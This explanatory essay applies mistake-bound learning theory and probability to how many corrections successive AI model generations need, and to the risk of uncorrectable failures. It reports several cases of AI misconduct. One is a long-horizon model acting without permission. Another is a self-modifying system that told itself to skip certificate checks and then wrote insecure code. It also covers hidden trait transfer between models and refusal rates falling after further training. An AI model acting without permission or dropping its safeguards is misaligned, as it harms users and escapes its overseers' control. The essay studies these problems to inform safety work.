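# Cumulative correction budgets across successive generations of AI models

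## Model generations, corrections and mistake bounds

Developers keep correcting a large language model after training it. When staff or users notice the model doing something the developers did not want, the developers change the model or the software around it, and they repeat this until the reports stop. Then they train a successor, which may fail in new ways and need its own corrections. These corrections add up across models, and their total may or may not have an upper limit. The first, simpler question is when a single model needs only a finite number of corrections, which learning theorists have been able to answer since the 1980s.

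A *generation* is a newly trained model that replaces or joins earlier ones. Patching an existing model does not start a new generation. A *failure* is an observed case of a model behaving in a way its developers did not want. A *correction* is a change developers make to a model or its safeguards in response to one failure, so a retraining run that answers five separate failures counts as five corrections. The *correction budget* of generation k, written M_k, is the number of corrections it needs before it stops failing. The *cumulative total* is the sum of the budgets so far. Whether it stays finite over an endless run of generations depends on how quickly the M_k shrink.

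OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one round of this work. The company had deployed a model for long-running tasks for limited internal use, and the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the observed failures, worked to reduce the model's tendency to act without permission, added monitoring of whole task runs, and then restored limited access. The restored model was a patched version of the same generation. The changes to the model and the added monitoring count as corrections, but the new evaluations do not, since a test changes nothing in the model. OpenAI reports that improving on the evaluations drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in production.

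The count omits failures that nobody observes. A model that gives subtly wrong medical advice to people who never find out adds nothing to M_k, so a small M_k can mean a sound model or an inattentive developer. The count also omits failures after which no correction is possible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. To handle irreparable mistakes, they give each step a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of those probabilities high. A count of corrections cannot serve this purpose, because no further corrections would be possible after the first catastrophe.

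### The mistake-bound model

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives the standard mathematical treatment of a learner that improves by making mistakes. The learner receives inputs one at a time, with no separate training period. For each input, it predicts 0 or 1 and then finds out whether the prediction was right. A fixed function, the *target*, determines the right answer to every input. The learner knows only a class of candidate functions that contains the target. For a language model, the inputs could be requests, with 1 meaning "refuse" and 0 meaning "comply".

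A *mistake bound* is a limit on the total number of mistakes a learner can make, regardless of which candidate is the target, which inputs arrive or how long the process runs. It holds even if an adversary who knows the learner's weaknesses chooses the inputs one by one.

For a finite class of rules, a simple procedure called the *halving algorithm* limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the class holds 1,024 candidate rules about which requests a model should refuse. The algorithm keeps a list of the rules that agree with every answer revealed so far, and it predicts whatever the majority of them predict. When the majority is wrong, the algorithm removes every rule that was wrong, which is at least half the list. After one mistake at most 512 rules remain, after two at most 256, and after ten at most one. The target rule is never wrong, so it always stays on the list. After ten mistakes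 it is the only rule left, and the algorithm cannot make an eleventh. For N rules the limit is log₂ N mistakes, regardless of the number of requests.

The limit also holds if the algorithm revises its list only after a mistake. That version resembles patching quite closely, since each failure leads to one change, and a bound on mistakes is therefore a bound on M_k. Littlestone also relates mistake bounds to learning by *equivalence queries*, in which a learner proposes a complete rule and receives either confirmation that the rule is right or a counterexample. A learner with mistake bound M can be turned into one that needs at most M + 1 queries. Releasing a model and waiting for the next failure report is rather like making such a query, except that no one ever confirms that the model is right.

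A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. In Littlestone's example, an adversary can repeat one harmless input as often as he likes before moving on to inputs the learner cannot yet handle. A developer who has made nine of a possible ten corrections and then seen no failures for a year cannot tell from the bound whether the tenth failure is still to come.

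### The Littlestone dimension

The number of rules in a class is a crude measure of how hard the class is to learn. Two of Littlestone's examples, put in terms of refusals, each have 1,024 rules but very different mistake bounds. In the first, exactly one of 1,024 requests is dangerous, and the rules differ only in which one. A learner that complies with every request until corrected makes one mistake, on the dangerous request, and then knows the rule. In the second, 1,023 requests are ranked from most to least dangerous, and the model should refuse everything above an unknown cutoff. An adversary can present the middle request, contradict the learner's prediction, and repeat this on the half still in doubt, forcing ten mistakes.

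The measure that separates the two cases is now called the *Littlestone dimension*, a name it received from Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*. They illustrate it with four rules and three inputs:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input B | 0 | 1 | either | either |
| Input C | either | either | 0 | 1 |

The inputs form a tree with A at the top. The next input is B if the right answer to A is 0, and C if it is 1. Each of the four paths down the tree gives a pair of answers that fits one of the four rules. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which, for every path, at least one rule in the class fits all the answers along it. The dimension here is two, because a tree of depth three has eight paths and would need eight different rules.

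An adversary can use the tree to force mistakes. He first presents A. If the learner predicts 0, he declares the answer to be 1 and presents C. If the learner predicts 1, he declares the answer to be 0 and presents B. He then contradicts the second prediction too, so the learner has made two mistakes, yet some rule in the class fits both answers. Against a deterministic learner, he could have chosen that rule in advance by working out the learner's predictions. The same method forces d mistakes on a tree of depth d. Randomising the predictions does not help much. Ben-David and colleagues show that an adversary who chooses each branch by coin flip still causes d/2 mistakes on average.

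The dimension is also an upper limit on the best learner's mistakes. Littlestone's optimal algorithm keeps the same list as the halving algorithm, but when an input arrives, it divides the surviving rules by their answer and predicts the answer of the group with the higher dimension instead of the one with more votes. If the surviving rules together have dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their two trees under the new input would give a tree of depth d + 1. So at least one group has a dimension below d, and a wrong prediction leaves the algorithm with such a group. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension zero only the target remains, so an algorithm that starts at dimension d makes at most d mistakes.

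For a finite class, the dimension never exceeds log₂ N, and it can be much smaller, as the single dangerous request shows. Majority voting can make more mistakes than the dimension. Littlestone constructs nine rules on eight inputs for which the halving algorithm can make three mistakes, while the optimal algorithm never makes more than two. An infinite class may have a finite dimension, but even a simple one may not. Plaut and colleagues cite the class of all cutoffs on the interval from 0 to 1 as an example. If requests carry a continuous risk score and the right cutoff could lie anywhere, an adversary can keep halving the range of possible cutoffs forever, so no mistake bound exists. Rounding the scores to 1,023 levels restores a bound of ten mistakes.

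These bounds treat all mistakes as equally bad, and they change a great deal when some are worse than others. If complying with the single dangerous request even once is unacceptable, the learner must refuse every request until it has learned that the request is harmless, which can mean 1,023 wrongful refusals instead of one wrongful compliance. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off for learned checkers of a language model's reasoning, where accepting a faulty step is usually worse than rejecting a sound one. They define a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the fewest total mistakes for any permitted number of wrongful acceptances, and they find that permitting one more can eliminate an arbitrarily large number of wrongful rejections. Ruling out an irreparable failure by caution alone may therefore require a very large budget for correcting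 ordinary mistakes.

### What a finite budget assumes

Even for a class of finite dimension, the guarantee requires that the target stay fixed and belong to the class, and that the learner receive feedback on every mistake. Patching a language model meets some of these conditions better than others.

The fixed target is the easiest assumption to defend. It requires only that the right answer to a given request stay the same, so the bound holds even if people invent new attacks on the model every day. The right answer does sometimes change. A developer may decide in March that the model should give nurses the dosage information it had been refusing them since January, which makes some of January's corrections wrong. But the developer knows when this happens and can restart the learner. With 1,024 rules, the limit is then ten mistakes for each period between changes, and the total stays finite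 as long as the number of changes does.

It is harder to say whether the target lies inside the class. For a language model, the class is the set of behaviours that the available patches can produce, and nobody has listed them. If every fine-tuning run that removes one failure brings another back, perhaps no reachable behaviour satisfies the developers on all requests, or perhaps the training method loses earlier corrections, which the halving algorithm preserves by construction. In either case the guarantee no longer holds. Ben-David and colleagues call the assumption that the target lies in the class "rather strong", and without it there is no finite limit on mistakes. One can still bound *regret*, the learner's mistakes minus those of the best rule in the class, and that bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. Recent theory still makes the assumption, as when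 Balcan and colleagues suppose that some checker in their class always agrees with a human expert.

Random errors in the feedback do less damage. If the target is in the class but each revealed answer is wrong with probability at most one quarter, Ben-David and colleagues' bound for 1,024 rules is about 52 expected mistakes, measured against the true answers. That is about five times the noiseless figure, and it still doesn't depend on how many inputs arrive. A developer can therefore tolerate a fair number of mistaken failure reports, provided the mistakes in them are random rather than systematic.

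The third assumption, that every mistake comes to light, is plainly false of a deployed model. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) considers a generator that must produce valid strings from an unknown language, where a language is an infinite set of strings. At each step, the generator outputs a string and then sees a new member of the language, but it is never told whether its own string was valid. With N candidate languages, it can still limit its mistakes to log₂ N, so for 1,024 candidates the limit is again ten.

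The method is related to halving. Every candidate language starts with weight 1, and the generator outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest combined weight. When the genuine string appears, the weights of languages that lack it drop to zero, and the weights of languages that contain it but lack the generator's output double. Because the generator chose the heaviest string, the doubling never adds more weight than the zeroing removes, so the total never rises above N. Each mistake doubles the true language's weight, which cannot exceed the total, so the generator makes at most log₂ N mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also use a Littlestone-style tree to construct, for every N, a class on which no generator can guarantee fewer mistakes. Again, the bound does not limit when the mistakes occur. If two languages share a million strings and differ in the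 rest, a sensible generator makes at most one mistake, and it may come only after the shared million are used up.

So a steady supply of correct examples can replace failure reports, at least when there are finitely many candidates. Developers have such examples for some tasks, but are unlikely to have one for every output the model produces. Correct examples are a weaker substitute when the class is infinite. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) considers classes of Littlestone dimension d, for which a learner with full feedback can keep its mistakes to at most d. It shows that a generator without that feedback can keep its mistakes over T steps to the order of d·log(1 + T/d), and that for some classes no generator does better. For those classes, mistakes grow without limit, and in a long run each doubling of its length adds mistakes in proportion to d.

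A generator's mistake bound can also depend on whether it is given the number of steps in advance. Li and colleagues construct classes in which a generator given this number can be limited to one mistake, however large the number is, while a generator that must be ready to continue indefinitely has no finite mistake bound. A model with a fixed retirement date may have a lower mistake bound than the same model in open-ended service.

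## When the total number of corrections stays finite

Even if every generation has a finite correction budget, the cumulative total may have no limit. The argument that it has none starts from three premises:

1. Each generation's correction budget is finite.
2. Developers never stop producing new generations.
3. Infinitely many of those generations need at least one correction.

The cumulative total then exceeds any finite limit. If the limit is 500, the total has passed it by the time 501 generations have each needed a correction. The proof uses only the third premise, which implies the second, since infinitely many generations cannot need corrections unless infinitely many exist. The second is still worth stating separately because someone may reject it for other reasons, such as expecting AI development to end. The first premise only excludes the case where a single model needs corrections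 forever.

Failing generations can be rare and still satisfy the third premise. One in every hundred is enough, and so is a sequence in which they lie ever further apart, at the 10th generation, the 100th, the 1,000th and so on.

To show that the total number of corrections is unlimited, the third premise must give a lower bound, meaning a number of corrections that the generations cannot avoid. An upper limit is not enough. Suppose a mistake bound guarantees that no generation needs more than ten corrections. After K generations these limits add up to 10K, which grows forever, but the actual total can stay finite. If the first three generations need ten corrections each and all later ones need none, the total is 30 and every guarantee holds.

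### Fresh targets and switching targets

Suppose developers correct each model with a filter that decides, for each request, whether to let the model's own answer through. The right answer to a request may stay the same, but each new model gets different requests wrong, so the right filter changes with each generation. Suppose also that an adversary chooses the right filter for each generation from a class of Littlestone dimension d, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner. Nothing the learner found out about earlier filters restricts this choice, so the adversary can force d mistakes in every generation, which gives a lower bound of Kd mistakes over K generations.

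If the optimal algorithm is restarted at each release, he can force at most Kd mistakes. Twenty generations can therefore require 200 corrections with the 1,023 ranked requests, where d is ten, and 20 with the single dangerous request, where d is one.

Nobody designs a new model's flaws to defeat its developers, so this worst case is a poor forecast of how many corrections real models will need. But it shows that separate guarantees for each generation cannot ensure a finite total. That requires some connection between one generation and the next. The third premise is a claim about real models and still needs its own evidence.

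The halving algorithm works badly when the target changes, because it cannot restore a rule it has removed. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) avoids this problem by keeping a weight for each of n "experts", the sources of predictions that the learner combines. In one version of the method, every expert passes a small share of its weight to the others after each trial. An expert that has been wrong for a long time can then regain weight quickly once it becomes the best.

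Their bound compares the learner with someone who knows in advance when the best expert changes and which one comes next. If the best of n experts changes S times in ℓ trials, the learner's extra loss is at most on the order of S·log n + S·log(ℓ/S). The first term is the loss from having to find the new best expert after each change, and the second is the loss from not knowing when the changes happen. The bound is hard to read as a number of corrections because, as *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) notes, it is relative and asymptotic. It leaves out the best experts' own losses and gives a rate of growth without exact constants.

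*A Unified Analysis of Dynamic Interactive Learning* (Gao, Maranzatto and Reyzin, 2022) gives more explicit numbers. In its setting, which models recommender systems and similar services, a learner proposes one of n candidates. If the proposal is wrong, the user answers with another candidate that is closer to the target. This feedback gives more information than "right" or "wrong", so the figures do not transfer directly to the filter, but they show how much it helps to know something about how the target moves. The table applies the paper's bounds to 1,024 candidates, assuming that the feedback is correct and the learner is told when each new generation begins.

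| Where the next target can lie | Limit for 20 generations | Limit for 100 generations | Added by each further generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere among the 1,024 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 |
| In an unknown pool of four | 80 | 240 | 2 |
| At one of four known neighbours of the last target | 48 | 208 | 2 |

Restricting the target's movement reduces the limit on mistakes per generation by a factor of five, but all three limits still grow in proportion to the number of generations. These are again upper limits, but Gao and colleagues also construct problems of the third kind on which every algorithm makes about as many mistakes as the limit allows.

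A learner that is not told when the target moves needs a larger allowance for mistakes. For 19 moves in a million rounds, the extra allowance is about 325 mistakes, which is more than any figure in the 20-generation column. Developers don't need this extra allowance for a new release, because they know its date. They may still need it if the people using a model gradually start asking for different things.

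Gao and colleagues take a more general theorem from earlier work by Emamjomeh-Zadeh and others. Before learning starts, the learner assigns a probability to every possible sequence of targets. If feedback is correct, its expected number of mistakes is at most log₂(1/λ), where λ is the probability it gave to the sequence that actually occurs. This limit rises by one mistake per generation if the learner gives each new target a probability of one half, and by about 0.0145 if it gives each a probability of 99%, so in both cases it grows without bound. The limit stays finite only if the probabilities the learner gives the new targets approach 1 fast enough.

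### Whole counts and expected counts

"Fast enough" means something different for actual corrections than for expected ones. Actual corrections come in whole numbers, and a sum of whole numbers is finite only if all but finitely many of them are zero, so some generation must be the last that needs a correction. Budgets that fall from 40 to 12, 5 and 2 and then stay at 1 forever still add up to an unlimited total.

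A developer can only estimate how many corrections a future generation will need, and an expected count can be a fraction. An expected count of 0.2 might mean an 80% chance of no corrections and a 20% chance of one. Expected counts can therefore shrink forever without reaching zero, and their sum is finite only if they shrink fast enough.

| Expected corrections in generation k | Total after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | With no end |
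|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 | unlimited |
| 1/k^1.1 | 2.68 | 4.28 | 5.57 | 10.58 |
| 1/k² | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.64 |

The 1/k total grows without limit, as Nicole Oresme proved in the 14th century. Generations 3 and 4 together add more than one half, because each adds at least a quarter. Generations 5 to 8 also add more than one half, because each adds at least an eighth. Every doubling of the number of generations adds at least another half. The 1/k² total, by contrast, stays below 1.65. Expected counts that fall as 1/k^s have a finite total if and only if s is greater than one. Counts that fall by a fixed percentage each generation always have a finite total. For example, if the first generation needs 40 corrections and the expected number halves each time, the expected total is 80.

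The table also shows that a finite record is weak evidence of whether the total has a limit. The total has a limit with 1/k^1.1 but not with 1/k, yet after 100 generations the two totals differ by less than one correction. The 1/k total takes about 22,000 generations to pass 10.58, the limit of the 1/k^1.1 total.

If the expected total is finite, the actual total is finite with probability one, because any positive probability of an infinite total would make the expected total infinite. The actual total can still be finite when the expected total is infinite, and whether it is depends partly on whether the generations fail independently.

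### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

Let q_k be the probability that generation k needs at least one correction. The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas relate the sum of these probabilities to the number of generations that need correction.

By the first lemma, if the sum of the probabilities q_k is finite, then with probability one only finitely many generations need any correction. Since each budget is finite, so is the total. The proof uses only the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If q_k is 1/k², the probabilities for all generations after the 100th add up to about 1%, so the chance that any of them needs a correction is at most about 1%. Starting from a late enough generation makes this chance as small as one likes. The lemma does not require independence, so it applies even if every model inherits the same data, code and staff.

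The second lemma covers an infinite sum and, unlike the first, requires independence. If generations need corrections independently of one another and the q_k add up to infinity, then with probability one, infinitely many generations need corrections. Suppose q_k is 1/k. The chance that none of the generations from 101 to 1,000 needs a correction is 100/101 × 101/102 × … × 999/1,000, which cancels to 100/1,000, or 10%. For generations 101 to 10,000 the chance is 1%, and it approaches zero as the range grows. So with probability one, some generation after the 100th needs a correction, and the same argument applies from any later generation.

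Without independence, this conclusion can be false. Suppose a single hidden flaw in a company's training method passes into every generation. The developers improve their safeguards each time, so generation k's catch all but the most subtle 1/k of possible flaws. Nobody knows how subtle this flaw is, so generation k has a 1/k chance of failing, as before, and these probabilities still add up to infinity. But once the safeguards are good enough to catch the flaw, they catch it in every later generation too, so only finitely many generations fail, whereas infinitely many would fail if each had its own independent flaw.

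Real generations fall between these two cases, since they share methods and staff but also differ in ways their developers do not foresee. To cover such cases, Paul Lévy's extension of the lemmas replaces each q_k with the probability that generation k fails *given everything before it*. With probability one, infinitely many generations fail exactly when these conditional probabilities add up to infinity. In the single-flaw example, the conditional probability drops to zero as soon as one generation passes without a failure, so the sum is finite.

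Lévy's version also gives the third premise a probabilistic form. If every generation has at least a 1% chance of needing a correction, whatever developers have learned from earlier ones, the need for corrections never ends. Someone who expects a finite total must therefore believe that this chance eventually falls below 1%, and below any other fixed level.

### Failures that cannot be corrected

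So far every failure has been one that developers can correct, and an endless supply of those might amount to no more than permanent maintenance work. Uncorrectable failures call for a product of probabilities instead of a count. Let p_k be the hazard of generation k, the probability that it causes such a failure given that no earlier generation did. The chance of getting through K generations without one is

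(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_K).

This product does not assume independence, because each hazard is already conditional on the earlier generations' having caused no such failure.

Over an endless sequence, the product stays above zero exactly when the hazards have a finite sum and each is below one. Because 1 − p ≤ e^(−p), the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it falls to zero if that sum grows without limit. Conversely, suppose the sum is finite and each hazard is below one. From some generation onwards, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half, so the chance of surviving all of those generations is more than one half. There are finitely many earlier generations, each with a positive chance of survival, so the whole product is positive.

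With a constant hazard of 1% per generation, the chance of no uncorrectable failure is 37% after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. If the hazard also starts at 1% but falls as 0.01/k² in generation k, the chance levels off at about 98.4%.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies the same condition to a system that repeatedly changes itself. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum, which leaves a positive probability of never accepting one. At one point Scrivens calls such a system "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability one. That is too strong, because a probability of 0.01/k² at the kth change gives a finite sum but still leaves a 1.6% chance of accepting at least one unsafe change.

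For a constant hazard, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a half-life, the time after which the chance of having kept control has fallen to one half. They are concerned with schemes in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If each attempt has a probability p of ending in permanent loss of control, and attempts come at intervals of length τ, the half-life is

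t½ = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p).

For p = 1%, the half-life is 69 intervals, or about 34 years if the intervals last six months and 138 years if they last two years. For small hazards, the half-life is close to 0.69 × τ/p, so halving the hazard has nearly the same effect as doubling the interval. Engels and colleagues suggest that policy and system design might make such risky occasions much less frequent. They also warn that the steps in real oversight may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors.

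The same arithmetic appears in debates about nuclear war. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* argues that even a very low yearly likelihood, if it never decreases, makes catastrophe nearly certain over enough years. That condition matters because hazards that never decrease add up to infinity. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects to treating the years as repeated coin flips, because their probabilities are interdependent and conditions are likely to change over a long period. Interdependence alone does not undermine the survival product, which uses conditional hazards. Changing conditions keep the long-run chance of survival above zero only if the hazards fall fast enough for their sum to be finite.

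Hazards can also fall without the models becoming any safer. Suppose experts are evenly divided over whether a way of building models carries no hazard or a constant hazard of 2% per generation, and have no further evidence. The first generation's hazard is then 1%. If 100 generations pass without an uncorrectable failure, the harmless hypothesis becomes much more likely, and the next generation's hazard is about 0.23%. The chance of getting through those 100 generations is 57%, compared with 37% for a constant hazard of 1%, and it approaches 50% over an endless sequence. The hazards have a finite sum because each generation without such a failure is evidence that the method is harmless. If the method does carry the 2% hazard, an uncorrectable failure is still certain eventually.

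If each failure has the same small chance r of being uncorrectable, whatever came before it, the chance that developers can correct all T failures is (1 − r)^T. For a given r, this chance depends only on the cumulative number of failures. With r at 0.1% and ten failures per generation, 100 generations produce 1,000 failures, and the chance of correcting all of them is again 37%. If the failures stopped at 1,000, the chance would stay at 37% however many more generations followed. If they continued forever, an uncorrectable one would be certain to come eventually, even though developers could correct almost all of them.

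### Finite horizons and the pace of release

One may object that no real sequence of models is infinite. Companies close, governments intervene, and some later technology may replace the models. The total number of corrections is then finite whatever the budgets are, so whether an infinite series of budgets would have a finite sum seems not to matter in practice.

The objection is right that summability is a poor guide to the size of the total over a limited period. Budgets that start at 100 corrections and fall by 10% each generation are summable but add up to about 995 after 50 generations, while a constant budget of one correction per generation is not summable but adds up to only 50. The same is true of hazards. If the hazard in generation k is 0.01/k, an uncorrectable failure is certain in the long run, but the chance of avoiding one is still 93% after 1,000 generations and does not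 fall to one half until nearly 10³⁰ generations.

Safety standards in other industries tolerate hazards whose sum over time is infinite. As Engels and colleagues note, US regulators want the frequency of core damage in a nuclear reactor to stay below one in 10,000 per year. A constant hazard at that level would eventually produce an accident, but the chance of going a century without one is 99%.

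Summability matters when nobody knows how many models will follow. If the expected budgets are summable, a single number limits the expected total for every possible sequence length, so a developer can promise to keep the expected total below it. Otherwise, any such promise must specify how many models it covers. For readers who reject infinite sequences, Scrivens also states results for a fixed number of steps and a fixed total risk.

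When the horizon is finite, people can choose how many generations it contains. The next table compares two release schedules over 30 years. Releasing a model every six months gives 60 generations, and releasing one every two years gives 15.

| | 60 generations | 15 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Total corrections, ten per generation | 600 | 150 |
| Expected corrections, 10/k in generation k | 46.8 | 33.2 |
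| Expected corrections, 10/k² in generation k | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Chance of no uncorrectable failure, hazard 1% | 55% | 86% |
| Chance of no uncorrectable failure, hazard 0.01/k² | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With constant budgets, the slower schedule removes three quarters of the corrections without lowering any generation's budget. It removes almost none when budgets fall as 1/k², because most of the corrections are made to the first few models. Slowing down therefore helps most when later generations are no easier to correct than earlier ones, which is also when the total would otherwise grow without limit.

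The table assumes that a generation needs the same number of corrections no matter how long its developers waited to release it. But a model released after two years may change as much from its predecessor as four models released six months apart would have changed in total. If it also needs as many corrections as those four combined, the slower schedule does not reduce the total number of corrections.

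A slower schedule also keeps each model in service longer, so more of its failures have time to appear. A model may need ten corrections before it stops failing, but developers may retire it after six months, having made only four. On a fast schedule, developers then make fewer corrections per generation than the budgets indicate, because they replace each model before finding everything wrong with it.

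Uncorrectable failures are a further difficulty, which economists have studied for technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue that faster technological development typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever occurs, partly because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Their argument depends on the source of the hazard. They distinguish state risk, which comes from remaining at a dangerous level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from the experiments that lead to the next level.

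The paper acknowledges, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that permanent stagnation can lower transition risk by avoiding advanced experiments. Running the same experiments sooner leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. Speed raises transition risk if the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, as it might if hurried developers tested each model less. But as long as there is any state risk, the growth rate that minimises total risk is still above zero.

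For AI models, the hazard of a release is a transition risk, and the hazard of leaving an existing model in use is a state risk. The survival product counts one hazard per generation, so it captures transition risk well but captures state risk well only if every generation is in use for about the same length of time. Ending the sequence stops the release hazards, but the last model remains in use, along with any undiscovered failures. Developers can reduce that state risk by withdrawing the model or replacing it with a safer one, but not by adding a new generation while the old models stay in use.

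## Which corrections carry over to the next model

Later generations may need fewer corrections because they start with some of the corrections developers made to earlier models. A correction *carries over* if it survives in a later generation without anyone making it again, which depends largely on where developers put it. If they only adjusted the old model's parameters, they lose the correction when they train a successor from scratch. If they kept the training examples, wrote down a rule or built a filter, they can apply the same measure to the successor without waiting for it to fail.

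### What a successor inherits

For each failure, developers can keep a *regression test* that recreates the circumstances and checks whether the failure has returned. If a model once revealed a customer's address that it had found in a spreadsheet, the test gives every successor the same spreadsheet. A successor that fails the test needs the correction again, but the developers learn of the failure before release and already know a remedy that worked once. The test becomes misleading if a successor has learned to handle that one spreadsheet but not to protect addresses in general, which can happen when test cases get into the training data.

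Training data carry corrections over more directly. Safety examples show a model how to respond to difficult requests, and preference data record which of two answers is better. Developers can reuse both on a successor. Preference data lose some of their value as models change, because they compare an older model's answers, which a newer one may never give. Later training can also undo their effect. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of how models keep learning after initial training, warns that each round of updating risks eroding what earlier rounds established.

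The usual remedy is *replay*, mixing old examples into the new training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) tests it on toy networks that first learn rules of conduct from people and then train in a sandbox that rewards only finishing the task. In one group of networks, 500 rounds in the sandbox without replay raised the probability of breaking the rules from below 0.7% to 99.9%. At every learning rate tested, the probability passed 99% after only five exposures to each situation. With full replay, the networks kept the conduct they had learned, and one type of network broke the rules at most 0.01% of the time.

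Replay also preserves rule-breaking. Networks trained with full replay on 2,000 sandbox rounds and then 20,000 rounds with people still broke the rules about 10% of the time, close to the sandbox's share of all rounds. These networks are too small to show how fast a large language model forgets, but the result shows why developers who replay old data need to remove the mistakes in it first.

Written rules are easy to pass on. Developers can put the same document in a successor's instructions or train the successor to follow it, and a more capable model may apply it better than its predecessor did. A rule fails when the successor can do things the rule's writers did not foresee. For example, the rule "Never send a payment without approval" does not clearly cover a model that starts a second program, which then sends the payment.

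Faulty rules carry over just as easily. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system that rewrites its own instructions. Some of its practice tasks used websites whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for, and the system added an instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

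Developers can also make corrections in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, by choosing which texts a model learns from. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four versions of a model whose pretraining data differed in its coverage of AI. All four then went through the same further training, which included 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them safety examples, and 270,000 preference pairs. The versions pretrained on positive accounts of AI still behaved better than the baselines, so the choice of pretraining text can have effects that later training does not erase. To carry these effects over to the next model, developers must filter each new collection of text again, and an old filter may miss problems that people have only recently begun to write about.

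A *deployed classifier* is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. Developers can reuse it unchanged with a successor model because it does not depend on the model's parameters. It works less well when the successor's outputs differ from the earlier model's, for instance when harm comes from a long series of individually harmless actions. The classifier also leaves the underlying fault in place, so the old failure returns if a customer runs the successor without it.

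### Inherited faults

An unintended habit can spread in the same ways as a correction. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors more and more often over several generations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin".

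Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality, but the habit spread to other modes through a feedback loop in training. The company withdrew the personality in March. Mentioning goblins does little harm, but OpenAI found the source of the fault only after several generations of models had displayed it.

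The goblins were visible in the models' text, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat. A developer who trains a successor on an older model's output might therefore pass on a fault that nobody could find by reading the data.

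Nief and colleagues find the effect fragile. It appears when researchers use LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them, and it is strongest when that addition is of intermediate size. It disappears when they train all the parameters. It also depends on the instructions before the question. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before any training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the instructions. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains those results.

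A judge model can even pass a trait to a student model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of invented words or numbers, and showed them only the scores from a judge with a favourite animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, list and animals, two failed a validity check, and in 17 the student's preferences shifted detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. One that Kim and Choi use to illustrate the size changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the student's actual choice of animal barely changed. When judges preferred rude or harsh answers, however, some of that tendency did appear in the student's answers.

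Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. A successor built on a new base may therefore avoid hidden faults of this kind, but developers also cannot count on hidden transfer to carry their corrections over.

### Whether safety training survives

Several groups have measured how refusals change when a system trains further or accumulates experience. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) let three small models improve their mathematical reasoning on problems the models had generated, and measured refusals of 520 harmful requests held out from the rest of the experiment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The figures from that paper are for requests to write malicious code.

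| Experiment | System | Change | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 500 training steps | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 500 training steps | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 500 training steps | 96.2% | 72.1% |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-480B agent | three rounds of stored experience | 99.4% | 54.4% |
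| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B agent | 20 revisions of its workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% |

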